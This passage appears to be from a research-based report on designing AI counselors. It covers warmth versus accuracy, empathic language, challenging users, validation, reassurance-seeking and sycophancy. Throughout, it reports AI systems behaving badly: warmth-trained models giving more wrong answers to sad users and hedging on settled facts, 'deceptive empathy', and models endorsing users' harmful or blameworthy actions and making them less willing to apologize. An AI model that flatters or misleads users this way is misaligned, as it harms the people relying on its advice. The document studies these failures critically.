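The researchers took a balanced sample of 1,617 conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from about 100,000 that ChatGPT users had donated. The sample included factual, creative and technical requests, requests for advice, and requests that ChatGPT had refused. The researchers instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its meaning or facts. They checked 50 of the rewrites against the originals.

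They then fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself. They measured warmth with a program that calculates whether a text is more likely to follow phrases such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters agreed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

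Both versions of each model answered 500 general-knowledge questions, 500 that invite common misconceptions, 500 on medicine and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgments.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. After warmth training, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average rise, adjusted for model and task, was 7.43 points.

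The researchers also added a sentence about the user to the same questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when the user admired or deferred to the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. In other versions, the user stated a wrong answer as a belief, and the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

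| What the user's message contained | Rise in error rate (points) | Extra wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 7.43 | 74 |
| Question and admiration or deference | 5.24 | 52 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 | 119 |
| Question and a wrong belief | 11 | 110 |
| Question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 | 121 |

These figures equal extra errors per 1,000 conversations only if every conversation contains one such question, and many conversations with an AI counselor contain none. If one in ten contained such a question, and all the users asking were sad, warmth training would add about 12 wrong answers per 1,000 conversations. A service with 100,000 conversations a week would then give about 1,200 more wrong answers, some of them about medicines or symptoms.

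The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, but the averages in the body are the better basis for planning, and most of them are below 10 points.

The warm models also hedged when users had not stated a belief. The university's announcement, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), describes a user who asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model said yes, but the warm model replied that there were "lots of differing opinions out there". It seems to have learned to avoid firm statements in general, not just to agree with users.

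Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

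In the most important check, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations, but with colder replies that were direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently below the warm models'. Fine-tuning alone therefore did not seem to cause the warm models' additional errors.

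Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect than fine-tuning, but when users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen-32b and 12 in Llama-70b.

All five models date from 2024, and the questions had clear right answers, unlike most of what people discuss with a counselor. Most of the training conversations were not about emotional problems. The experiment shows that a simple, common way of adding warmth can do damage, but other methods and newer models may produce different results.

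### Whether warmth must cost accuracy

The cold version may not have been an ideal control, because training a model to be brief and direct might improve its accuracy and hide any harm caused by training on the conversations. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) used controls trained on the same data and attributed much of the lost accuracy to distribution shift, a mismatch between the new training text and the text a model learned from earlier. The donated ChatGPT conversations contain replies from old models, so a newer model could get worse by imitating them, whatever their tone.

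Warmth still had drawbacks in some of those experiments. Using reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, to increase empathy made the model worse at recalling facts and less honest about users' beliefs. Training a model to adapt its tone to the task gave better results on honesty and sycophancy, while training for warmth increased empathy more consistently.

Telling a model to be accurate can make it too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations. With an ordinary system prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely failed to give validation that was due. A prompt to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then more often failed to validate when they should have. On a smaller set of scenarios, two of four models still became colder with a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth,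 so one added instruction is evidently not enough to get the balance right.

Warmth can also replace help, even when everything in the reply is true. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, call this goal displacement. Their example is a user who has lost a job, has two months of savings, is scared, and asks what to do first. A useful reply acknowledges the fear and tells the user to apply for unemployment benefits today, work out monthly spending and check health insurance. A reply that shows goal displacement tells the user to take time to process the loss and reach out to friends.

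To detect displacement, raters ignore every sentence that only offers support and check whether the rest is a complete answer. The test does not penalize a warm answer that also helps. Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios, collected 4,134 replies from 18 models, and scored them without knowing which model had written each one. In 130 scenarios the user faced a practical obstacle, and in half of these the user was also distressed. Llama 3 8B showed displacement in 37.7% of those 130 scenarios and OpenAI's GPT-4o in 17%. Five models never did, including OpenAI's later GPT-5.4.

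Displacement was also largely separate from sycophancy. In one set of 80 replies, human raters judged 28 sycophantic and 6 displaced, but only 3 were both. A counselor can give all the practical steps or none of them, whether it flatters the user or disagrees.

Some models made the opposite mistake and gave advice when the user only wanted empathy. Across 35 such scenarios, Mistral 7B did this in 41.9% of its replies, and DeepSeek-V3, which never offered comfort in place of practical help, did it in 22.9%. Making such a model less warm overall would probably make it a worse counselor.

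Training can reduce displacement. Ariel and Laban compared versions of OLMo-2, an open model, from successive stages of training. In scenarios that combined distress with a practical obstacle, 52.3% of replies were displaced both before and after fine-tuning on example answers. The figure fell to 13.8% after the developers trained the model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Language models scored most of these replies, so the exact percentages are less certain than those in the main comparison.

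An AI counselor can therefore be warm and still help, and poor training data may explain part of the apparent loss of accuracy. But a warmer version may still be less accurate than the one before it. The benchmark covers only the first reply in a conversation and does not test whether the advice is correct, so a good score cannot rule out the errors Ibrahim's team found.

### Whether an AI counselor can be genuine

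Genuineness is hard to carry over to a machine. A therapist who says "I'm sorry that happened" can be sincere or insincere, but it is unclear whether a language model can be either. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) compared AI counselors with human peer counselors and argued that a model cannot truthfully offer even a basic assurance such as "I understand". But leaving out small talk and self-disclosure lowered the AI counselors' interpersonal ratings in many sessions.

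Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) treat such language as a breach of professional ethics in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. They studied 137 sessions, including 110 in which trained peer counselors played the client and 27 that were simulated (*AI Counselors Cross Ethical Lines*). Licensed psychologists read transcripts and identified several kinds of violation, including one the team called "deceptive empathy" (UF Health, *AI therapists pose ethical risks*). But a psychologist's judgment that a phrase is deceptive does not show that users believed it.

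*The opportunities and risks of large language models in mental health* (2024) warns that a model's expressions of empathy may lead people to trust it more than they should, and that people with anxiety may be especially likely to do so. If warmth training also makes a model less accurate, users will trust it more even though it is less reliable.

Defenders of empathic language can reply that users know they are talking to a program, so "I'm sorry to hear that" may be only a courtesy, like a recorded apology for a late train. This argument works well for stock phrases but poorly for "I've been worrying about you all day", especially if a lonely user reads something like it every evening.

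Human therapists are capable of caring, even though they do not feel warm toward every client at every moment and researchers on positive regard do not expect them to. A user who believes that a program is capable of caring may be wrong. The client's perception of empathy predicts outcome better than the therapist's accuracy does, so a false impression of caring might be useful, but it would still mislead the user.

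Philosophers disagree about whether a language model could have feelings, so a counselor that insisted it felt nothing would also be claiming more than anyone knows. The safest course is for it to say nothing about whether it has feelings unless the user asks, and then to say plainly that it is an AI and that the answer is uncertain.

Most of the difficulty disappears if the counselor expresses warmth by talking about the user instead of itself. A statement about what the user has said or done can be both kind and true, and the user can correct it. The examples below are invented.

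| Doubtful wording | Problem | Warm and true alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "I know exactly how you feel." | Claims a shared experience | "It sounds as if the silence afterwards hurt more than the argument. Is that right?" |
| "I've been worrying about you all week." | Claims concern between conversations | "Last week you were dreading Thursday's appointment. How did it go?" |
| "I care about you so much." | Claims a feeling that nobody can verify | "You've been dealing with this alone for months. You deserve some help with it." |
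| "I'll always be here for you." | Makes a promise the company may not keep | "You can write here tonight if you can't sleep." |
| "I'm so proud of you." | Claims a personal feeling | "You made that call even though you were frightened. That took courage." |

The alternative about Thursday's appointment is true only if the system has a record of the earlier conversation, and the offer for tonight is true only if the service will be running. "I understand" and "I'm sorry that happened" are borderline. Most users probably hear them as ordinary politeness, but a specific sentence shows more understanding and gives the user something to correct. Some people may find the alternatives less comforting, so a team should test them with users.

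An AI counselor is genuine, then, when what it says matches what it can do. It does not invent a childhood or a bad day at work to seem closer to the user, or promise to remember something if it has no memory. A designer can check this without settling whether the model has feelings.

### How warm to make it

The evidence supports making an AI counselor clearly warm, but not as warm as possible. Clients strongly prefer a warm therapist to a cold one, and warmth is linked to better outcomes consistently enough to make coldness a poor choice. No study here shows that making an already friendly model very affectionate would help its users, and the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues gives good reason to expect some harm.

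The user's mood should affect how the counselor words an answer, but not the facts in it. Suppose a user writes in despair that their antidepressant is useless and that it must be fine to stop taking it at once. The counselor can acknowledge how discouraging it is to take something for weeks and feel no better. It should then tell them, as it would tell a cheerful user, that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and that they should talk to the prescriber first.

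The kind of warmth should also fit the request. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) uses an existing framework that divides empathy in written support into three parts: acknowledging an emotion, interpreting the person's situation and inviting the person to say more. The researchers strengthened one part at a time by adjusting a model's internal activity as it wrote. A user who wants to be heard may need an invitation to continue, while a user who asks what to do about an eviction notice may need one sentence of acknowledgment and then the deadline for a reply. If the request is unclear, the counselor can ask what the user wants.

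Developers should start with an accurate model and try making it warmer with a modest system prompt before fine-tuning it, because prompting reduced accuracy less in the 2026 experiment and is easier to undo. Whichever method they use, they should ask the original and warmer versions the same factual questions in three forms: alone, with an expression of sadness, and with both sadness and a mistaken belief. If the warmer version makes noticeably more errors, it is too warm or its training was faulty. Standard knowledge tests are not enough, because most of the warm models passed them but still gave sad users worse answers.

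Conversations also show signs of too much warmth, such as the counselor dropping a correction once the user sounds upset or presenting a settled fact as a matter of opinion. In one example from *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI counselors, a sympathetic reply treated misinformation about electroconvulsive therapy as one side of a legitimate debate. Other signs are replies with almost no content besides comfort, claims about the counselor's own feelings, and the same sympathetic opening in every message.

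Too little warmth is easy to miss because the replies may still be accurate and polite. *MHSafeEval* found that openly abusive language was rare, but some models were mechanical or dismissive. One told a struggling client, "It's not the end of the world." A counselor is also too cold if it gives a list of tips to someone who has asked only to be heard, or corrects a detail before acknowledging a loss. A user who responds to a page of sensible advice by describing again how bad the day was has probably not felt heard.

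## Deciding when and how it should challenge

Even a warm counselor has to decide whether and how to challenge a user whose plan works against the user's own aims. Challenging means questioning a user's belief, plan or behavior to help them change. People may feel better without changing anything if the counselor challenges them too little, but they may start defending the habit they came to change if it challenges them too much.

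### What counts as a challenge

Psychotherapy researchers usually call challenge "confrontation." *Confronting Patients* (Moeseneder, Figlioli and Caspar, 2017) defines it as drawing attention to a discrepancy the therapist has noticed. For example, a client may want company but fear rejection, or may avoid parties and not see this as a problem, though the therapist does. By this definition a confrontation can be gentle, even though the word sounds aggressive.

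Suppose a lonely user has turned down another invitation. The AI could challenge them by saying, "You've told me you want more company, and you said no to Saturday. What put you off?" This puts two things the user has said side by side and lets the user explain them. "You're lonely because you never make an effort" is hostile because it blames the user, and "Join a running club" is advice that ignores why the user said no.

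Studies don't always separate gentle questions from harsher confrontation. In addiction treatment, "confrontational" often describes a harder style in which the counselor takes charge and argues, so results from that field may be weak evidence about the effects of a gentle question.

### What happens when therapists confront clients

*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to a two-session checkup with a directive, confrontational counselor, the same checkup with a client-centered counselor, or a waiting list. Drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and was still down a year later. The confrontational style provoked more resistance, and clients who resisted more did worse at one year. The more a therapist confronted, the more the client was drinking a year later (r = .65).

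That correlation is very high, but the researchers randomly assigned the style, not the number of confrontations. Clients who were determined to keep drinking may have provoked more confrontations. The two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, but with 42 people in three groups, the trial could have reliably detected only a difference of about one standard deviation or more.

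Confrontation has had better results in ordinary psychotherapy. Möseneder, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of confrontations by therapists*, rated video recordings of 77 therapies. Confrontations tended to occur around ruptures and attempts to repair them. When the alliance had recently improved, sessions with a larger share of confrontation also had a larger share of rupture, so a recent improvement did not protect the relationship. Yet clients had better outcomes when therapists used confrontation as part of a repair than when they repaired the alliance without it or did not try to repair it. *How nice is good for patients and for therapy outcome* also describes earlier studies in which therapists with good relationships got clearly better results if they did not avoid confrontation.

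However, *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a systematic review, describes a study in which challenge and similar techniques were somewhat more frequent in cases that ended badly (r = .16 to .19). This doesn't show that challenge caused the bad outcomes, since therapists may challenge more when a client is stuck. Designers can't determine from these studies how many challenges a conversation should contain, so a quota would probably be a mistake.

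### Clients who resist direction

Some people dislike feeling steered. When they feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose, they try to restore it, often by doing the opposite of what that person wants. Psychologists call this reactance. Beutler, Harwood and colleagues (2011), in *Resistance/Reactance Level*, prefer the term to "resistance" because it places part of the responsibility on the therapist. For example, a client who never does the homework may be reacting to an overly controlling therapist.

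*Less Directiveness by Therapists Improves Drinking Outcomes of Reactant Clients* (Karno and Longabaugh, 2005) used ratings of videotaped alcohol treatment sessions with 141 clients. It found that the more reactant clients had better drinking outcomes when the therapist was less directive.

*Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* (Beutler, Edwards and Someah, 2018) pooled 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients. Highly reactant clients, who tend to resist being told what to do, did better with a reflective therapist than with a directive one, and the effect was large (d = .79). If outcomes follow a bell curve, an effect that size would put the average well-matched client ahead of about 79% of badly matched ones. Clients low in reactance did somewhat better with a directive therapist.

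The true effect may be smaller. The 2011 analysis by Beutler and colleagues found a similar average of .82, but individual results ranged from .14 to 1.40. Four of its 12 sets of results, covering about half the patients, came from papers by Karno and Longabaugh linked to one large alcohol trial. Five more came from papers Beutler co-wrote. Some studies inferred resistance from a diagnosis such as borderline personality disorder instead of measuring it in each client.

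Directiveness is different from challenge. A therapist can assign homework without challenging the client, and can challenge the client with an open question such as "How does that fit with what you want?" Research on reactance, or resistance to being directed, therefore applies mainly to how a counselor should word a challenge. For clients who resist direction, Beutler and colleagues recommend listening more, giving fewer instructions and presenting homework as an experiment.

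One of their suggestions, giving advice in the hope that the client will reject it, would be wrong for an AI counselor. They describe Ray, a cocaine user whose lawyer had sent him to treatment and who sat through two sessions in sullen silence. The therapist told Ray that he was not yet strong enough to discuss his relationships and should avoid anything personal. Ray disliked being called weak and began to open up. An AI counselor that used this tactic would be misleading its users, and some of them would follow the advice.

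An AI counselor can ask how direct a user would like it to be. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* notes that clients differ in how much they want warm support or focused challenge, and that those whose preferences are met complete therapy more often and have modestly better outcomes. If a user asks for gentleness, the counselor should still challenge them, but gently and without promising to agree.

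### How the client's reaction matters

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, studied challenges in text-based counseling together with the reactions to them. They first built a model that predicts from a transcript how the client would rate the alliance. They used 793 sessions from a Chinese online service, after which the 82 clients had filled in the 12-item WAI. GPT-4o drafted an explanation of each rating from the transcript, and one of two experienced supervisors corrected it. The researchers then fine-tuned a small Llama model to produce both the rating and the explanation, and tested it on clients whose sessions were not in the training data.

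CARE's predictions correlated with the clients' ratings at .52 for goals, .50 for tasks and .46 for the bond. The human counselors' ratings of the same sessions correlated with the clients' at only .22 to .30. This comparison gives CARE an advantage, because the counselors were rating the alliance as they saw it, not guessing how the client would rate it. Even so, therapists evidently can't assume that a session felt the same to the client as it did to them.

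CARE explains only about a quarter of the variation in clients' ratings, and its predictions can be too high when clients are polite. One client apologized for falling asleep and thanked the counselor for waiting. CARE predicted a bond score of 4.25 out of 5, but the client had given 1.25.

Li and colleagues next applied CARE to 300 other sessions whose messages were already labeled for the counselor's strategy and the client's reaction. They used regression to estimate how each combination related to the predicted alliance.

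| Counselor's strategy and client's reaction | Goals | Tasks | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge, positive reaction | 2.07 | 2.64 | 1.47 |
| Challenge, negative reaction | −1.70 | −2.74 | −1.77 |
| Support, positive reaction | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Support, negative reaction | −5.71 | −5.57 | −6.36 |

Challenges that clients took well were associated with a better alliance, especially on tasks, and support that clients took badly was associated with the worst alliance. Only these two results were statistically significant. The numbers are useful for comparing the patterns, but they can't be points gained or lost per message, since the questionnaire runs only from 1 to 5.

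In one of the sessions used to train CARE, the counselor mostly encouraged the client to talk and gave no practical suggestions. The client said, "I still don't know what to do," and added that the session had not been worth the money, so more sympathy would probably not have helped.

However, the analysis is partly circular. The alliance scores for these 300 sessions are CARE's predictions, not clients' ratings, and they are based on the same messages that contain the reactions. An angry reply would tend to lower the predicted score regardless of how the client would have rated the alliance on a questionnaire. The results are a good reason to watch how users respond, but they do not prove that challenge improves the alliance.

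### How much language models talk, ask and advise

A counselor has to leave room for a client to react before it can notice the reaction. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Mistral Medium and DeepSeek-V3.2 between June and August 2026. It used seven simulated clients, based on five psychological profiles, who had just learned that a close relative had dementia. Each client talked to all four models for up to ten turns, and a judge model, GPT-5.4, scored the 28 conversations.

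Three of the four models wrote 1.79 to 1.88 words for every word from the client, and Mistral Medium wrote 3.26. Average reply length ranged from about 280 words for DeepSeek to 590 for Mistral. All four models also offered solutions before exploring the situation, Mistral about four times per conversation and the others about once or slightly less.

Claude asked nearly four questions for every reflection, while GPT-4.1 reflected more often than it asked questions. The judge recorded no questions from Mistral in five of its seven conversations. These counts are rough because the judge gave each reply only one label and could miss a question at the end of a long message.

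The researchers expected the models to rush past emotional disclosures and take over work that belonged to the client, but the judge found no cases of the first and few of the second. Instead, the models acknowledged the feeling and then said too much. The four models did not differ reliably in how much the simulated clients' distress changed, although simulated clients can't tire of reading long replies as real clients might.

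The study did not test human therapists, so it can't show how far the models differ from them. People also read faster than they listen, and may type less than they would say aloud, so a ratio above one is less alarming in text than in speech. Newer models, or the same models with a system prompt written for counseling, may do better.

Human counselors can make the opposite mistake. Li and colleagues used CARE's explanations to examine a counselor who seemed to have weak alliances with clients. The counselor overused "mm-hmm", let discussions drift without a concrete goal, and gave vague suggestions. Making a language model talk less could produce the same result if it had nothing useful to add.

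*Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome* reports that frequent open questions were not linked to symptom change, so asking more questions is not enough either. It also describes a study in which clients controlled the conversation more than their therapists did, even when therapy went well, but the gap was wider when it went badly. An AI counselor should probably let the user direct most of the conversation, but not all of it.

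Long replies make it hard for the counselor to tell how a user took a challenge. If a 350-word message contains sympathy, a challenge and five suggestions, a user who answers "thanks, that helps" could be responding to any of them. The counselor can interpret the reaction to a short message with one challenge.

### A procedure for challenging

The most detailed account of how therapists handle this comes from Moeseneder and colleagues, who interviewed 15 therapists at a clinic in Bern. The therapists ranged from 10 to 70 when they rated how confronting they were on a scale from 1 to 100, but they described a similar sequence. They first built a secure relationship, then shaped the confrontation to suit the client, watched the reaction and dealt with any harm. These are opinions from volunteers at one clinic, not tested rules. Together with the other research, they suggest five steps for an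 AI counselor:

1. Understand first. The counselor asks what makes the plan attractive and checks its summary with the user. It can do this without endorsing the plan.
2. Connect the challenge to a goal the user has stated. If the user has not stated one, the counselor asks about goals before it questions anything.
3. Ask before telling. The counselor raises one discrepancy, in a sentence or two, as a question or an idea the user can reject. If it has information to add, it asks whether the user wants it.
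4. Read the reaction before doing anything else.
5. Continue if the user is thinking about the point, and ease off if the user feels attacked.

As an example of the third step, one therapist in Bern described offering a client with social phobia "a theory", that the client both fears rejection and longs for company, and then asking for the client's opinion. Other therapists sometimes confronted clients quickly, to give them no time to avoid the subject. This is a poor model for an AI counselor, which may know little about the user and can't see their face.

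The fourth step is the hardest, because a good reaction may be unpleasant. The therapists welcomed some irritation and uncertainty as signs that the client was reconsidering. They worried more about anger, fear and shame. They wanted clients only to think about what they had said, not to agree with it, and saw hasty agreement as a bad sign. The table adapts their observations to text conversations.

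| User's reaction | Possible meaning | Counselor's next move |
|---|---|---|
| Adds detail or connects the point to something else | Thinking about it | Ask one more question |
| Sounds unsure or mildly irritated but stays on the subject | Useful discomfort | Slow down and ask what the question brought up |
| Agrees at once | Wants to end the subject | Ask what might make the change difficult |
| Makes excuses or says the goal never mattered | Feels criticized | Admit that it may have misunderstood, and ask for the user's view |
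| Gives one-word answers or stops replying | Hurt, or just busy | Drop the point and ask later whether the question was unwelcome |

If the user seems hurt, the counselor should repair the relationship before returning to the subject. If the user has rejected the same challenge twice, a sensible default is to leave it for another day. No study here gives an exact limit, so a team should test this rule along with the rest of the procedure.

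When waiting would be dangerous, the counselor should challenge a user even if it does not yet understand their reasons. For example, a user who plans to stop an antidepressant tonight needs to hear about withdrawal now. A user in acute distress, however, may be unable to think about a discrepancy. The therapists preferred clients to be moderately aroused, neither indifferent nor overwhelmed, so the counselor should help them feel steadier first.

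### One conversation about a job interview

Nadia, an invented user, has been out of work for eight months. Last week she told the counselor that she wanted a job by summer. On Tuesday evening she writes that she is going to cancel Thursday's interview because she would only embarrass herself.

The counselor asks Nadia what she imagines going wrong. Nadia says her mind went blank at her last interview while three people watched her. "So it's that silence you're dreading, more than the questions?" the counselor asks. She says yes.

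The counselor waits until then to challenge her. "Cancelling would spare you that silence," it writes. "You've also told me you want to be working by summer. How do those fit together for you?" Nadia replies, a little crossly, that they obviously don't, but cancelling would be such a relief. She is irritated but still thinking about the question, so the counselor continues. It agrees that the relief would be real and asks how long it lasted the last time she cancelled an interview. She writes that it lasted about a day, and then she felt worse.

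The counselor asks Nadia whether she would like to work out what to say if her mind goes blank again. They settle on "Could I take a moment to think about that?" and she decides to practice it with her sister. Nadia has not promised to go to the interview, and the counselor does not press her. It suggests that she decide on Wednesday night, after practicing.

If she had replied "Fine, I'll go," the counselor would have asked what might still make her cancel. If she had mentioned that one of the interviewers used to bully her, the counselor would have dropped the challenge, because cancelling might have been the right choice. A counselor that began by arguing for the interview might never have learned about the bullying.

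An AI counselor that pushes too hard answers Nadia's first message with 300 words. It tells her that avoidance makes anxiety worse, that she is exaggerating the risk and that she must not cancel the interview, and it adds six interview tips. When Nadia writes that it doesn't understand, it responds with more evidence. She now has to defend her plan to cancel, and each reason she gives may make her more committed to it. She writes "ok, thanks" and cancels. A reviewer who checked only the facts might find nothing wrong with the replies.

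An AI counselor that never challenges its users tells Nadia that she knows her own limits and that cancelling the interview is a way of looking after herself. It offers to write the e-mail. She feels better at once and thanks it, but by summer she may have cancelled three more interviews.

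## Supporting a person without endorsing harmful beliefs or plans

The counselor that told Nadia to cancel her interview correctly recognized that she was frightened, but it wrongly treated her fear as a good reason to cancel. This is harmful validation, which means endorsing a belief or plan that harms the user or others. A counselor can avoid it without being less sympathetic, because it can take a feeling seriously and still question the conclusion the user draws from it.

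### The feeling and the conclusion

The psychologist Marsha Linehan made validation a central part of dialectical behavior therapy, which she developed for people who harm themselves or attempt suicide. A therapist who validates tells clients what is understandable in their feelings, thoughts or actions. NHS Scotland reminds clinicians that validation "does not necessarily imply approval".

Linehan described six levels of validation, and Bell, in *Validation*, advises therapists to choose the one that fits the situation and the goals of therapy. Two levels are easy to confuse: showing that a reaction has understandable causes, and agreeing that it fits the present facts. For example, someone whose classmates bullied them for years may feel sure that colleagues are laughing at them. The therapist can say that this fear makes sense given that history, without knowing whether anyone is laughing.

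The speaker in a Psychwire training video says it is easy to validate a reaction by its causes, "because all things are caused". An AI counselor can therefore validate a user's reaction this way whatever the user believes. But it needs evidence to agree that the user is right, and it usually has only the user's account.

Swales and Heard apply the distinction to self-injury, which may be the only way a client has learned to reduce unbearable emotion. The therapist can acknowledge that self-injury brings short-term relief and still help the client stop. The examples below are invented.

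| User's message | Feeling to acknowledge | Conclusion not to endorse |
|---|---|---|
| "Everyone at work hates me. I'm quitting today." | Hurt, and dread of going in | Everyone hates them, so they must leave today |
| "I ate far too much, so I'm not eating tomorrow." | Shame | Going without food will put it right |
| "He read my messages. I'm going to smash up his car." | Betrayal and anger | Revenge is justified |
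| "Tell me again that I locked the door." | Anxiety | One more answer will settle it |

"Your feelings are valid" is a poor reply to any of these messages, because the user may take it as approval of the plan. The counselor should name the feeling it is acknowledging and then address the plan separately.

### When reassurance keeps a disorder going

The message about the locked door differs from the others because even a true answer from the counselor could do harm. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have recurring unwanted thoughts, called obsessions. They relieve the anxiety these cause with repeated acts, called compulsions, such as washing or checking. Asking for reassurance can also be a compulsion.

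Suppose a driver goes over a pothole and wonders whether the bump was a cyclist. An AI counselor reasonably replies that the driver would almost certainly have noticed a collision. The driver feels better for a few minutes, then wonders whether the radio could have hidden the noise, and asks again. Each answer brings relief, which makes the driver more likely to ask the next time. The driver also doesn't learn that the anxiety would have faded without an answer.

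The standard psychological treatment, exposure and response prevention, breaks this cycle. Clients face whatever sets off the doubt and practice not carrying out the compulsion. Therapists often also ask relatives, with the client's agreement, to stop answering the repeated question. A tired spouse may eventually stop anyway, but an AI counselor will keep answering at any hour. If it keeps no record of earlier conversations, it can't tell that the user asked the same question last night.

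A counselor should answer a genuine question, but it should suspect reassurance-seeking when the user already has the answer, has learned nothing new since, and wants a certainty nobody could give. It might then write, "We've been over this a few times tonight, and the doubt keeps coming back. Could you try leaving it unanswered for ten minutes, then tell me what happens?"

The counselor can't diagnose OCD from a repeated question, and a worried parent may have good reason to ask twice about a baby's fever. A sudden refusal could also feel like a punishment. It is better to explain the pattern while the user is calm and agree on a plan, ideally one that the user's therapist knows about.

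### How often language models take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, March 2026) examines how AI models respond to the many people who ask them for advice about ordinary quarrels. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user against the evidence or the user's interest. The study counted how often models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, whereas earlier tests mostly counted agreement with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France".

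Researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of them, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

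The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had left their trash hanging on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

The main result, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is ambiguous. The figure probably means percentage points, because the paper's chart for the advice requests shows an average gap of 48 between the models and the human rate of 39%. The models' rate would then be about 87%, compared with only about 58% if the figure were a relative increase. Either way, the rate counts only replies that clearly took a side. The typical model did so on about 885 of the 3,027 requests, so most of its replies neither endorsed nor rejected the action outright.

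### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being someone in a dilemma whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's behavior. The first experiment also compared warm wording with neutral wording, and the second told participants that the reply came from either a human or an AI. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that the researchers had made sycophantic or critical.

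Participants then rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how the sycophantic groups' ratings differed from the others' on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
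| Imagined conflict, human or AI source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the closest to real use, but they came from a single conversation. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

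Neither warm wording nor the supposed source made a significant difference to either judgment, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the counselor sound colder or labeling it as an AI. This is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmth training causes errors, because that training changed what the models said as well as how they said it.

Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and, in the first and third experiments, were 13% more willing to use it again. A company that chose its counselor by user ratings would tend to choose the one that left people less willing to apologize. Developers can also build this preference for sycophantic replies into a model during training.

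The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. For the live chat, they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, so nobody knew who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The experiments also didn't include a counselor that acknowledged the user's anger and then asked about the other person, the alternative a designer would most want to test.

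### Which people to compare a model with

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a July letter in Science, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments showed cause and effect but questioned the comparison with people. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes the main objection: "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically." Top-rated comments from strangers may be blunter than what a friend would say in person. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic model might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

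In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single group of people is the right comparison for an AI, because people use the same system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. They had chosen people with no stake in the conflict because users often expect an AI to be neutral. Paid online workers gave similar results. It is not yet known whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

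Meng's objection affects how sycophantic the models look next to people, but it does not weaken the experiments, which randomly assigned the replies. The natural comparison for an AI counselor is a good therapist, who would seldom give a verdict on a quarrel after hearing one side, so the 39% endorsement rate is a poor target. According to the reply to Meng, warm wording did not cause the harm, so a designer can keep an empathetic tone.

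### Chats with users who had delusions

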